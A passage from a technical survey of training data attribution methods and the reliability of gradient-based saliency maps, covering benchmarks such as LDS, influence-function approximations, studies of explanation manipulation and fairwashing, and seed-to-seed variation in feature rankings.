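1. Draw random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output or loss on the test example.
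3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the recorded results and the sums.

The final score is the average of this over many test examples. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each to average out the randomness of training.

The LDS compares only ranks, so attribution scores that are all ten times too large get the same result as correct ones. It also assumes that the effect of removing several examples is the sum of their individual effects. If two training photographs are near copies, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and no pair of individual scores can match all three results by addition. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about joint effects in general and finds that predicting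 the outcome for a subset directly preserves them better.

### Better inverse Hessians

Poor LDS results for influence functions could mean that the theory doesn't apply to deep networks, or only that people calculate H⁻¹ badly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found good evidence that the calculation is a large part of the problem. The usual exact method is a matrix version of the geometric series

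1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

which converges slowly for small a. With a = 0.01, the first 100 terms add up to 63 instead of 100. Stopping early therefore understates the directions of low curvature, and Wang and colleagues showed that accurate scores depend on those directions. EK-FAC is faster, but more computation does not make it more accurate.

ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale the problem before running the series, which then needs hundreds of iterations instead of thousands. With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several trained networks. On a convolutional network, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions using EK-FAC alone. So influence functions can predict retraining moderately well even where their assumptions fail, though at a rank correlation of 0.6 many subsets are still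 in the wrong order.

### Exact derivatives of a whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) went further by calculating the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. The method works backwards through training, starting from the derivative of the test loss with respect to the model's final parameters. At each step, it loads the saved state and batch, calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the loss through that step, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. Adding up an example's effects across all steps gives its influence on the test loss. The REPLAY algorithm keeps storage small by saving a few states and recomputing the rest. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, the algorithm can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of training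 steps.

| Method | Setting | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, random 1% removed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | The same | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, random 1% removed | 0.97 |

On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the scores from EK-FAC and another method, TRAK, had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. The derivative is exact, but a linear approximation becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

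Part of the advantage comes from what is being predicted. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random starting weights and the order of the batches, so that only the data differed between runs. Earlier methods are designed to predict the average over many random runs, and no such method can predict how one particular seed will behave. Someone who wants to explain a particular model may well prefer the fixed-seed version, while a developer deciding which data to leave out when training the next model probably wants the average.

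MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. MAGIC also needs three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the model does, so a thousand test examples would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is one attempt to recover the derivatives for many test examples together.

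Results from 2026 support the method on short runs but not on long ones. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, repeated the fine-tuning of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with 400 retrained models and got scores comparable to the published ones for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, and the numbers overflowed. Clipping the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. When the same study attributed only 100 steps at a time, starting from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. An unstable product of matrices would explain both results, since a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 14,000 over 100 steps and to 10⁴¹ over 1,000.

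### The wrong optimiser

Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch matters. They retrained with one example missing from one update and compared the effect on the final loss with two estimates, one that unrolls plain gradient descent and one that unrolls AdamW, including its running averages.

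| Training run | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Unrolling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The numbers are rank correlations with retraining. Using the right optimiser raised the correlation in every case, but on the digits, where the relative gain was largest, the estimate was still useless. The learning rate mattered at least as much. Large steps move the weights out of the region where a linear approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the true error was between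 0.83 and 0.89.

These effects are hard to predict because one example in one update changes so little. Still, the figures at realistic learning rates are a reason for caution about individual scores. Deng and colleagues also tried choosing training data by its predicted effect a limited number of steps ahead. Short horizons often worked as well as, or better than, following the effect to the end of training, which is consistent with the *MathaMAGICal* result.

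### Training as a random process

Ilyas and Engstrom removed the randomness of training, while Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) include it in their analysis in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Training many times on the same data gives a distribution of networks, and removing an example changes that distribution. The mean may not reveal the change. If every network outputs 0.5 before the removal, and half output 0 and half output 1 afterwards, the mean is still 0.5.

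They therefore also measured the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the mean most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the mean only modestly but made the networks disagree much more with one another, so it produced the largest Wasserstein distance. They found similar cases among handwritten digits and confirmed by retraining that removing those examples changed the variance much more than the mean.

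This approach also helps to explain why influence functions work at all without convexity, the bowl-shaped loss that the usual derivation assumes. In the recursion for r_t, suppose training has gone on long enough for the weights to hover around one minimum, so that the Hessian and the example's gradient are roughly constant. On average the example's nudge per step is (η/N)∇ℓ_m. The derivative then settles where shrinkage and nudges balance:

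ηHr = −(η/N) ∇ℓ_m,  so  r = −(1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ_m

This is the influence function again. The argument holds only if the loss curves upwards around the minimum that training reached, but the loss can have any shape elsewhere. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for the distribution of training runs, in which influence functions are the limit of unrolled differentiation.

A second argument treats the trained weights as random draws with probability proportional to exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(θ)), which physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. Here βᵢ is the weight of example i. Differentiating the average output with respect to β_m gives

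∂E[f]/∂β_m = −Cov(ℓ_m, f)

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Bayesian influence function. It contains no Hessian, so it is defined even if the loss has many minima or flat directions. If the weights cluster tightly around one minimum, their covariance is approximately the inverse Hessian of the summed loss, and the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function.

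Both arguments justify using influence functions to predict how a small change in the data would affect a network, provided the network has trained for a long time and would still end up in the same region of weight space. They don't cover networks whose training stopped early, or the removal of data that would lead training to a different solution.

### Influence that changes sign

An ordinary influence function also gives each example one fixed score, as though its effect were the same throughout training. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of a few animals and plants. Such a network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then finer distinctions. Early on, giving "dog" more weight helped the network learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate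 mammals from birds, giving "dog" more weight made it worse at learning about "sparrow".

The researchers retrained the network without "dog" and compared the losses throughout training. The effect on "sparrow" changed sign as predicted. They also removed examples only during short periods of training. Removing an example had the largest effect during the period when its estimated influence peaked.

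The covariance formula suggests why influence peaks at transitions. Suppose a fraction π of the possible networks is still in the old stage and the rest have moved on. The difference between the stages then adds

π(1 − π) × (change in mean loss on example i) × (change in mean loss on example j)

to the covariance between the two losses. If the transition lowers both losses by 2, this term is 1 when half the networks have moved on, but only 0.36 when a tenth have. If the transition lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative. Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes of influence between tokens in language models, at times that match known stages of learning.

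A training example that helps early in a run and harms later may get a score near zero for the whole run, even though leaving it out of either stage alone would have changed the result. Unrolled differentiation and SOURCE can separate the stages because they calculate the example's effect during each part of the run before adding the effects up.

### Which part of the training image mattered?

Training data attribution picks out an example but not what the network learned from it. Training feature attribution scores regions of a training image for their effect on a particular test prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start with the cosine similarity between the two images' parameter gradients:

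S = cos(∇_θ ℓ(test image), ∇_θ ℓ(training image))

A positive value of S, the similarity between parameter gradients, means that a small training step on the training image would also lower the loss on the test image. The method then differentiates S with respect to the training image's pixels to produce a map, so it uses both parameter gradients and input gradients.

Bacha and George check the idea on a linear model with weight decay. All the training points lie on the first axis except one, (0, 2), whose label is 2. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the training points, plus a penalty of ½‖θ‖². The trained model predicts 0.8 at (0, 1). Training data attribution assigns all of the 0.8 to the training point (0, 2), and training feature attribution assigns it to that point's second feature.

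In their main demonstration, Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep and fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on this shortcut and often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such test photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It could not have shown the cause, because the square was missing. The most similar training images by S were sheep with squares, and their maps highlighted the square. When they put the square on a larger share of the sheep, the network relied on it more and the maps gave it more weight.

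They also ran a numerical test on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training photograph, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and took one more training step on the result. Keeping the top 20% lowered the test loss by 0.08, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. When they kept 70%, the advantage over random selection was no longer clear. Training on the whole photograph lowered the loss by 0.22, more than any selection did, so the low-scoring pixels also mattered. The 1,000 image pairs came from only 50 test photographs, which probably makes the reported confidence intervals too narrow.

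Taking one extra training step is very different from retraining. The method compares gradients at the final weights, and *MathaMAGICal* found that a similar comparison at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. Bacha and George tried influence functions instead, but the same unusual or mislabelled images ranked highest for many different test images. The red square experiment therefore shows that the method can find a strong shortcut that its designers planted, but it does not yet show how reliable the maps are when nobody knows the answer in advance.

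### What is feasible for large language models

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated the computation and storage that training data attribution would need for the largest language models. Calculating a gradient for every training sequence takes about as much computation as one pass of training. If each gradient is compressed to 16,384 numbers, the gradients for 60 billion sequences take up about a petabyte of storage, which a large company can afford. Searching the stored gradients is then fairly quick. The researchers considered attribution feasible but stressed that nobody knew how accurate it would be at that scale. Outsiders would also need access to the training data, which companies mostly keep private.

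Accuracy is still the harder problem. Researchers have applied influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters, but retraining such a model many times to test them is infeasible. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, comparing gradients on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took three GPU hours. On a 1-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC took five hours, ten times as long as comparing gradients. The benchmark gives no time for EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model.

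Many evaluations avoid retraining by checking whether a method retrieves the training documents that state a given fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this test from the LDS. The two can disagree because a document that states a fact might have little effect when many others repeat it, and a document that never mentions the fact might have taught the model the form of the answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes earlier findings that the most influential examples often do not state the fact, though this mismatch shrinks in larger models.

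*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data under controlled conditions. The examples ranked most influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property being studied, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering language models' training data.

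So far, the predictions best supported by retraining are about fine-tuning runs and short stretches of pretraining, on models of up to about two billion parameters and for a small number of test examples. For a full pretraining run, attribution scores are useful for finding documents to investigate. Showing that a document caused a behaviour still requires training without it, at least on a smaller model or from a late checkpoint.

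## How much of an explanation does the training loss leave undetermined?

Retraining on the same data with a new random seed can produce an equally accurate network with different attribution maps. This is possible because functions with nearly the same training loss can have very different input gradients. The softmax function and the shape of the data each allow some of this variation, and a developer can use either to choose what a map shows.

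### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to every logit therefore does not change the probabilities or the loss at any input. But it adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of each logit.

In a two-class network with logits x₁ and −x₁, x₂ has no effect. Adding 100x₂ to both logits gives x₁ + 100x₂ and −x₁ + 100x₂. At the input (1, 1), both versions of the network give the first class a probability of 0.88.

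| Quantity differentiated | Original network | With 100x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
| First logit minus second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of the first class | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a baseline of zero, its scores for the first logit are (1, 0) in the original network and (1, 100) in the altered one. Neither completeness nor implementation invariance rules out this difference, because both axioms treat the logit as the function to explain, and the two logits are different functions.

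Explaining a difference between logits removes the shift, but with more than two classes the user has to choose which class to compare with. The log-probability compares a class with all the others at once. Its gradient is

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

and ∇g cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. The drawback is that this gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. In the example it is (2(1 − p₁), 0), so its direction stays the same while its length falls.

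Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. But the probabilities don't determine whether one score rose or the others fell, since adding the same function of the input to every score turns one case into the other without changing the probabilities.

The result of a deletion test also depends on which output is measured. Setting x₂ to zero in the altered network lowers the first logit by 100 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when testing an attribution map this way.

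### Why the last layer does not add a shift

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. This holds for an arbitrary network, but training limits the shift that can be added to all the logits. Let the last layer compute z_k = v_kᵀh(x) for each of K classes, where h(x) is the vector of activations below it. Adding a constant bias for each class would not change the input gradient.

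The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the y_k, so these derivatives sum to zero. Adding up the parameter gradients of all the rows gives

Σ_k ∂ℓ/∂v_k = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) h(x) = 0

Each step of gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the rows, s = Σ_k v_k, unchanged. The average logit, sᵀh(x)/K, does not affect the softmax output. If the last layer starts at zero, the logits sum to zero at every input throughout training. If its weights start as independent random values with standard deviation σ, each entry of s/K has standard deviation σ/√K, which is about 3% of σ for 1,000 classes.

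In the example, the altered network's rows, (1, 100) and (−1, 100), sum to (0, 200). Gradient descent on the last layer could not have produced this sum from small starting weights, and could not remove it.

Mini-batches and momentum also preserve s because they only combine gradients, but three things can still move the shift:

- Weight decay shrinks s towards zero, since the loss never pushes back.
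- Adam rescales each weight's update. If the derivatives for three classes are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its first step changes the matching weights by about η, −η and −η, which add up to −η. With two classes the derivatives are always equal and opposite, so Adam preserves the sum as well.
- The lower layers change h(x), so sᵀh(x) can change while s stays fixed. This is a side effect. Adding the same vector to every row leaves the derivative of the loss with respect to h(x) unchanged, so the loss never favours one shift over another.

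Logit gradients from an ordinary training run are usually less arbitrary than one would expect from softmax's shift invariance alone. Someone who receives a finished network can't rely on this, because whoever supplied it could have added the same function of the input to every logit after training. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look orderly because the logits partly model the distribution of the data.

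### Training a network to give a chosen map

The usual loss has no term for the attribution map, but a developer can add one. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to minimise

classification loss + λ × penalty on the attribution maps

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They have in mind a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex, and who hides this from a regulator instead of correcting it.

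One penalty was the squared distance between each map and a fixed mask. It trained the network to produce maps that highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture shows. Heo and colleagues tested 10,000 new photographs and counted a map as fooled if this distance fell below a threshold they chose. They computed the LRP maps in this test at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM maps fooled | Accuracy after, LRP | LRP maps fooled |
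|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 72.5% | 26.6% |

In a harder task, Heo and colleagues trained networks to swap the maps for two objects in one picture. In collages of elephants and fire engines, the map for "elephant" was meant to highlight the fire engine, and vice versa. With LRP, this worked for about 95% of collages on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50, and none on DenseNet121.

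Fooling one explanation method often fooled others. The networks trained to make LRP maps highlight the frame also produced gradient maps that highlighted it for 67% to 88% of photographs, although the penalty did not involve those gradient maps.

Heo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a network's maps misleading without making the network depend on the pixels they now highlight. They trained a DenseNet121 to give low scores to the pixels its Grad-CAM map originally ranked highest. They then altered pixels in order of importance and measured how far the output fell. When they followed the original network's maps, the output fell almost equally in the original and the manipulated network, so those maps still described the manipulated network. When they followed the manipulated network's own maps, the output fell less than when they altered pixels at random.

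Grad-CAM passes the weight randomisation test, so passing that test doesn't show that a method resists this kind of manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and producing convincing false maps from it reduced top-5 accuracy by about 10%. But the penalty in that experiment used the plain input gradient, and an attacker who used SmoothGrad itself in the penalty might lose less accuracy.

### Changes that realistic data cannot reveal

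Similar accuracy still allows many individual predictions to change. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, set a stricter condition, that the outputs on realistic data stay the same. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. Now the bank adds taxes as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of income in tax, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score:

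0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × taxes

Every real applicant gets the same score as before, but judging by the gradient, the decision now seems to depend almost entirely on money. For a man with an income of 1, gradient × input gives the attributions (0.9, 400.1, −400). The two financial attributions still add up to 0.1, so someone who knew to group them would uncover the trick.

The new gradient describes the function correctly, since an applicant whose income rose while their taxes stayed the same would get a very different score. But no such applicant exists, so the gradient misleads the bank's customers, who want to know how the bank treats real applicants.

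Anders and colleagues generalise this to curved data manifolds. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D features, the outputs on the manifold determine the slopes in d directions at each point and leave the other D − d free. A function can therefore have the same outputs on the data and any chosen slopes in the free directions. If the slopes and the target map's entries are all at most ½ in size, in coordinates that follow the manifold, each of the d fixed entries is off by at most 1, and the mean squared error of the whole map is at most d/D. For a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, this bound is below 0.01. A target map that points mostly along the manifold could not be reproduced, because the data fix that part of the gradient.

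The theorem shows only that such a function exists. To find one, Anders and colleagues trained a copy of each network to minimize the squared difference between its logits and the original's, plus the squared difference between its attribution map and a picture of the number 42. They did this for networks that classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. On test images, the new maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target. The mean squared change in the output probabilities was around 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced the 42 under the input gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

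Their defence projects each gradient onto the directions that stay on the manifold. In the loan example, this removes the component along (0, 0.4, −1), the direction in which taxes and income stop matching. Both versions of the score then have the gradient (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender dominates again.

For real images, the directions have to be estimated. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and took the directions from its derivatives. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. Training a network to falsify the projected maps directly was much less successful.

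The projection discards what the engineer with two thermometers wanted to know, which is what happens when one breaks and the readings no longer agree. It also makes the explanation depend on an estimate of the manifold, which Anders and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and difficult to obtain for data like ImageNet.

### Two copies of one feature

Anders and colleagues also write that training essentially chooses the off-manifold part of the gradient at random. More precisely, the training algorithm determines that part, based partly on the starting weights, because the loss does not constrain it. The example of the two thermometers that always agree, which are in effect two copies of one feature, is enough to show this.

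In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit their records perfectly. Since both weights receive the same updates, their difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value d, and training ends at

w₁ = (1 + d)/2,  w₂ = (1 − d)/2

| Starting weights | Final weights | Larger weight in absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | Neither |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | First |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | Second |

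All three models fit perfectly any data in which the features agree. But the second model's gradient shows that raising x₂ lowers its output, which correctly describes the model without giving any useful information about the target.

If the starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, d is as likely to be positive as negative, so each feature ranks first half the time. Smaller starting weights bring the two scores closer together but don't change these odds. If d is 0.001, the trained weights are 0.5005 and 0.4995, and a ranking still puts one feature above the other. Weight decay shrinks d towards zero, so the two features approach a tie whatever their starting weights.

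### How much maps differ between seeds

Correlated features in real data also leave explanations partly undetermined. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose the label is positive when x₁ > 0 and negative when x₁ < 0. A function that equals sin(x₂) + 2 for positive x₁ and sin(x₂) − 2 for negative x₁ has the correct sign on both sides, but its gradient depends only on x₂, apart from a narrow strip where the two pieces join. The two classifiers agree only on labels, so their losses can differ, and the theorem alone doesn't show that training would produce such a pair.

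They then measured what training does produce. For each of five datasets in tables, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and another 500 that each differed by a single training example. They compared input gradients for the same test input across 24 networks at a time. These are average rank correlations:

| Dataset | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed | Different inputs, same network |
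|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Seizure detection | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit default | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult income | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

On seizure detection, two networks' maps for the same recording were hardly more alike than one network's maps for two different recordings. Different predictions can't explain most of that variation, because at least two networks predicted different labels for only 6% of test cases. On German credit, two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their five most important features, but that dataset has only 800 examples, and at least two networks predicted different labels for 57% of test cases.

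Explanations still vary between networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the speech network wav2vec2 with nine seeds to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent of a command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the networks gave the same answer for nearly every recording. For each pair of networks, the researchers compared the top 20% of input features in the two attribution maps and measured the share that appeared in both. Unrelated maps would share about 20%. Integrated Gradients was the most consistent of the four methods tested, but on most tasks its maps shared less than 50%. Averaging the scores over each word did not make the maps more consistent.

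Silencing whole words and measuring the change in output gave much better agreement, but only for intent. Shen and colleagues suggest that a command's intent depends on a few particular words, so the networks must rely on much the same ones. Cues to a speaker's gender, they think, are spread over the whole recording, and a network can use any of them. These cues are redundant in the same way as the duplicated feature, but there are many more of them.

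They treat low agreement as a fault of the attribution methods because they assume that networks with such similar behaviour rely on comparable features. The duplicated feature shows why that assumption can fail. The gradients (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) disagree, but each is correct for its own model. Low agreement between seeds can therefore come from a noisy method or from networks that really differ. Telling which requires changing a single cue in the input and checking whether the networks respond differently.

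Some studies have traced variation in explanations to the network or to the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) studied networks that analyse students' behaviour in online courses, using an explanation method that is itself random. Changing the network's seed altered the importance scores a great deal. Changing the explainer's seed had a much smaller effect, and almost none in two of four courses. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared several methods on the same ten fine-tuned models and found that they favoured different words and positions, so at least some of the differences came from the methods.

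Summaries over many attribution maps can be more stable than the individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) calculates correlations between the rankings that differently trained image classifiers give to regions of a picture. Most of these correlations stayed stable across random seeds.

### Is a stable ranking impossible?

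Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, claim that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, for instance its average absolute SHAP value. They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
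- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Their premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model f gives j more importance and another model f′ gives k more importance. Models with weights (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) are one such pair. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′. But f′ gives k more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to f′.

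Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs. This makes an error in the deduction unlikely, but Lean cannot check whether the definitions express the intended idea, and here one of them is too strong. Faithfulness requires ranking j above k for f and k above j for f′. A stable ranking would have to do both, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Declaring a tie does not help, because a tie fails to put j above k and is therefore unfaithful to f.

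The slogan "pick two" is correct under a looser definition of faithfulness, which Caraker and colleagues adopt later in the preprint without changing the earlier one. Under this definition, a ranking is unfaithful only if it puts two items in the opposite order from the model. A tie puts neither item first, so giving up completeness does resolve the conflict.

The premise, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry, deserves more scrutiny than the proof. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. This argument requires the features to be interchangeable, not correlated. For example, if two interchangeable features are independent and the target is x₁ + x₂, the weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have equal errors and opposite rankings.

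Correlated features need not be interchangeable. Let the target be x₁ alone, and let x₂ have correlation ρ with it, both with variance 1. A linear model that gives x₂ at least as large a weight as x₁ has a mean squared error of at least (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.05 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.005 for ρ = 0.99. If training reliably gets below this error, every trained model gives x₁ the larger weight. But when the correlation is high, a wrong ranking raises the error only slightly, so small amounts of noise in the data or the training can cause one.

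Symmetry also shows only that models with opposite rankings exist. Training produces them only if it favours one feature in some runs and the other in the rest. Caraker and colleagues give a mechanism for this in gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another. Whichever feature the first tree uses explains part of what its correlated partner could have explained, so later trees use the partner less. For neural networks, they describe their general argument that ties have probability zero as informal, and they claim the result only if training makes one feature in each group dominant. This condition fails for a linear model with two identical features and weight decay, because every run ends in a tie.

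If each of two features is equally likely to rank higher, any fixed ranking of them is wrong for half the models, and two training runs produce different rankings half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

### What averaging over models gives up

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their importance scores. Black and colleagues had found that averaging input gradients over several networks roughly doubled the agreement between maps on their main measures. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion to the preprint, reports that the benefit is clearest when features have a correlation of at least 0.7.

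In tests on artificial data, two single models ranked a pair of correlated features in different orders 16% to 19% of the time, while two averages over 25 models disagreed 3% to 4% of the time. If the features were truly interchangeable, each order would appear half the time, however many models were averaged. The models must therefore have used the paired features slightly differently, perhaps only because of the particular sample of data, and averaging made that difference visible.

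Features tie exactly only if the set of models is balanced, meaning that each feature in a group is dominant equally often. Training with different random seeds achieves this only approximately. With two identical features, averaging 25 models reduces the typical gap between their weights to a fifth of what it is in a single model, but chance still determines which feature is ahead. Reporting a tie therefore requires a rule. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test and rank two features only if their average difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. About 5% of truly equal pairs will still be ranked by chance.

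Confirming a small but real difference in importance between two features requires training many models. For an error rate of 5%, the number required is about 2.71(σ/Δ)², where Δ is the average difference and σ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. For the hardest pair of features to rank in a breast cancer dataset, σ/Δ was about 6.7, so ranking them takes about 120 models.

Averaging also discards the order of the features within a group. For m interchangeable features, this is log₂(m!) bits, or 6.9 bits for a group of five. Caraker and colleagues argue that little is lost, since retraining would have changed that order. Their argument is reasonable for someone studying the data or the training procedure, but less so for someone who has to use one particular model. If a company deploys the model with weights (1.5, −0.5), raising x₂ alone lowers its output, whatever the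 other models would have done.

The average may not describe a typical model. Averaging the signed weights (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the gradient of the two models' average prediction. Averaging their absolute values, as the preprint does with SHAP values, gives (1, 1), but no perfect model in this example has weights that add up to 2. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and that model's own scores, with a warning that the model's own scores are unstable.

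## Does gradient descent favour networks whose gradients mark the features they use?

The training loss permits many different input gradients, but gradient descent does not select among them at random. If it consistently favoured networks whose largest gradients fall on the features that matter, saliency maps would be more trustworthy than the loss alone guarantees. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the assumption that features with larger input gradients, in absolute value, matter more to the prediction. Anyone who reads a bright pixel in a saliency map as an important pixel relies on this assumption.

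### Retraining on part of the image

Deletion tests can mislead because the damaged images are unlike those the network was trained on. Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by blanking out the highest-ranked pixels in every image, then training a new network on the altered training images and measuring its accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-ranked pixels are the informative ones, accuracy should fall much further than it does after blanking out random pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though every measurement takes a full training run.

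Shah and colleagues wanted to compare high-ranked pixels directly with low-ranked ones, so they defined a score called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy when keeping the top k% of pixels − accuracy when keeping the bottom k%

They set all other pixels to zero and trained a separate network for each term. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new network than those with the largest.

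| Network and data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, house numbers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher when keeping 10% of pixels |
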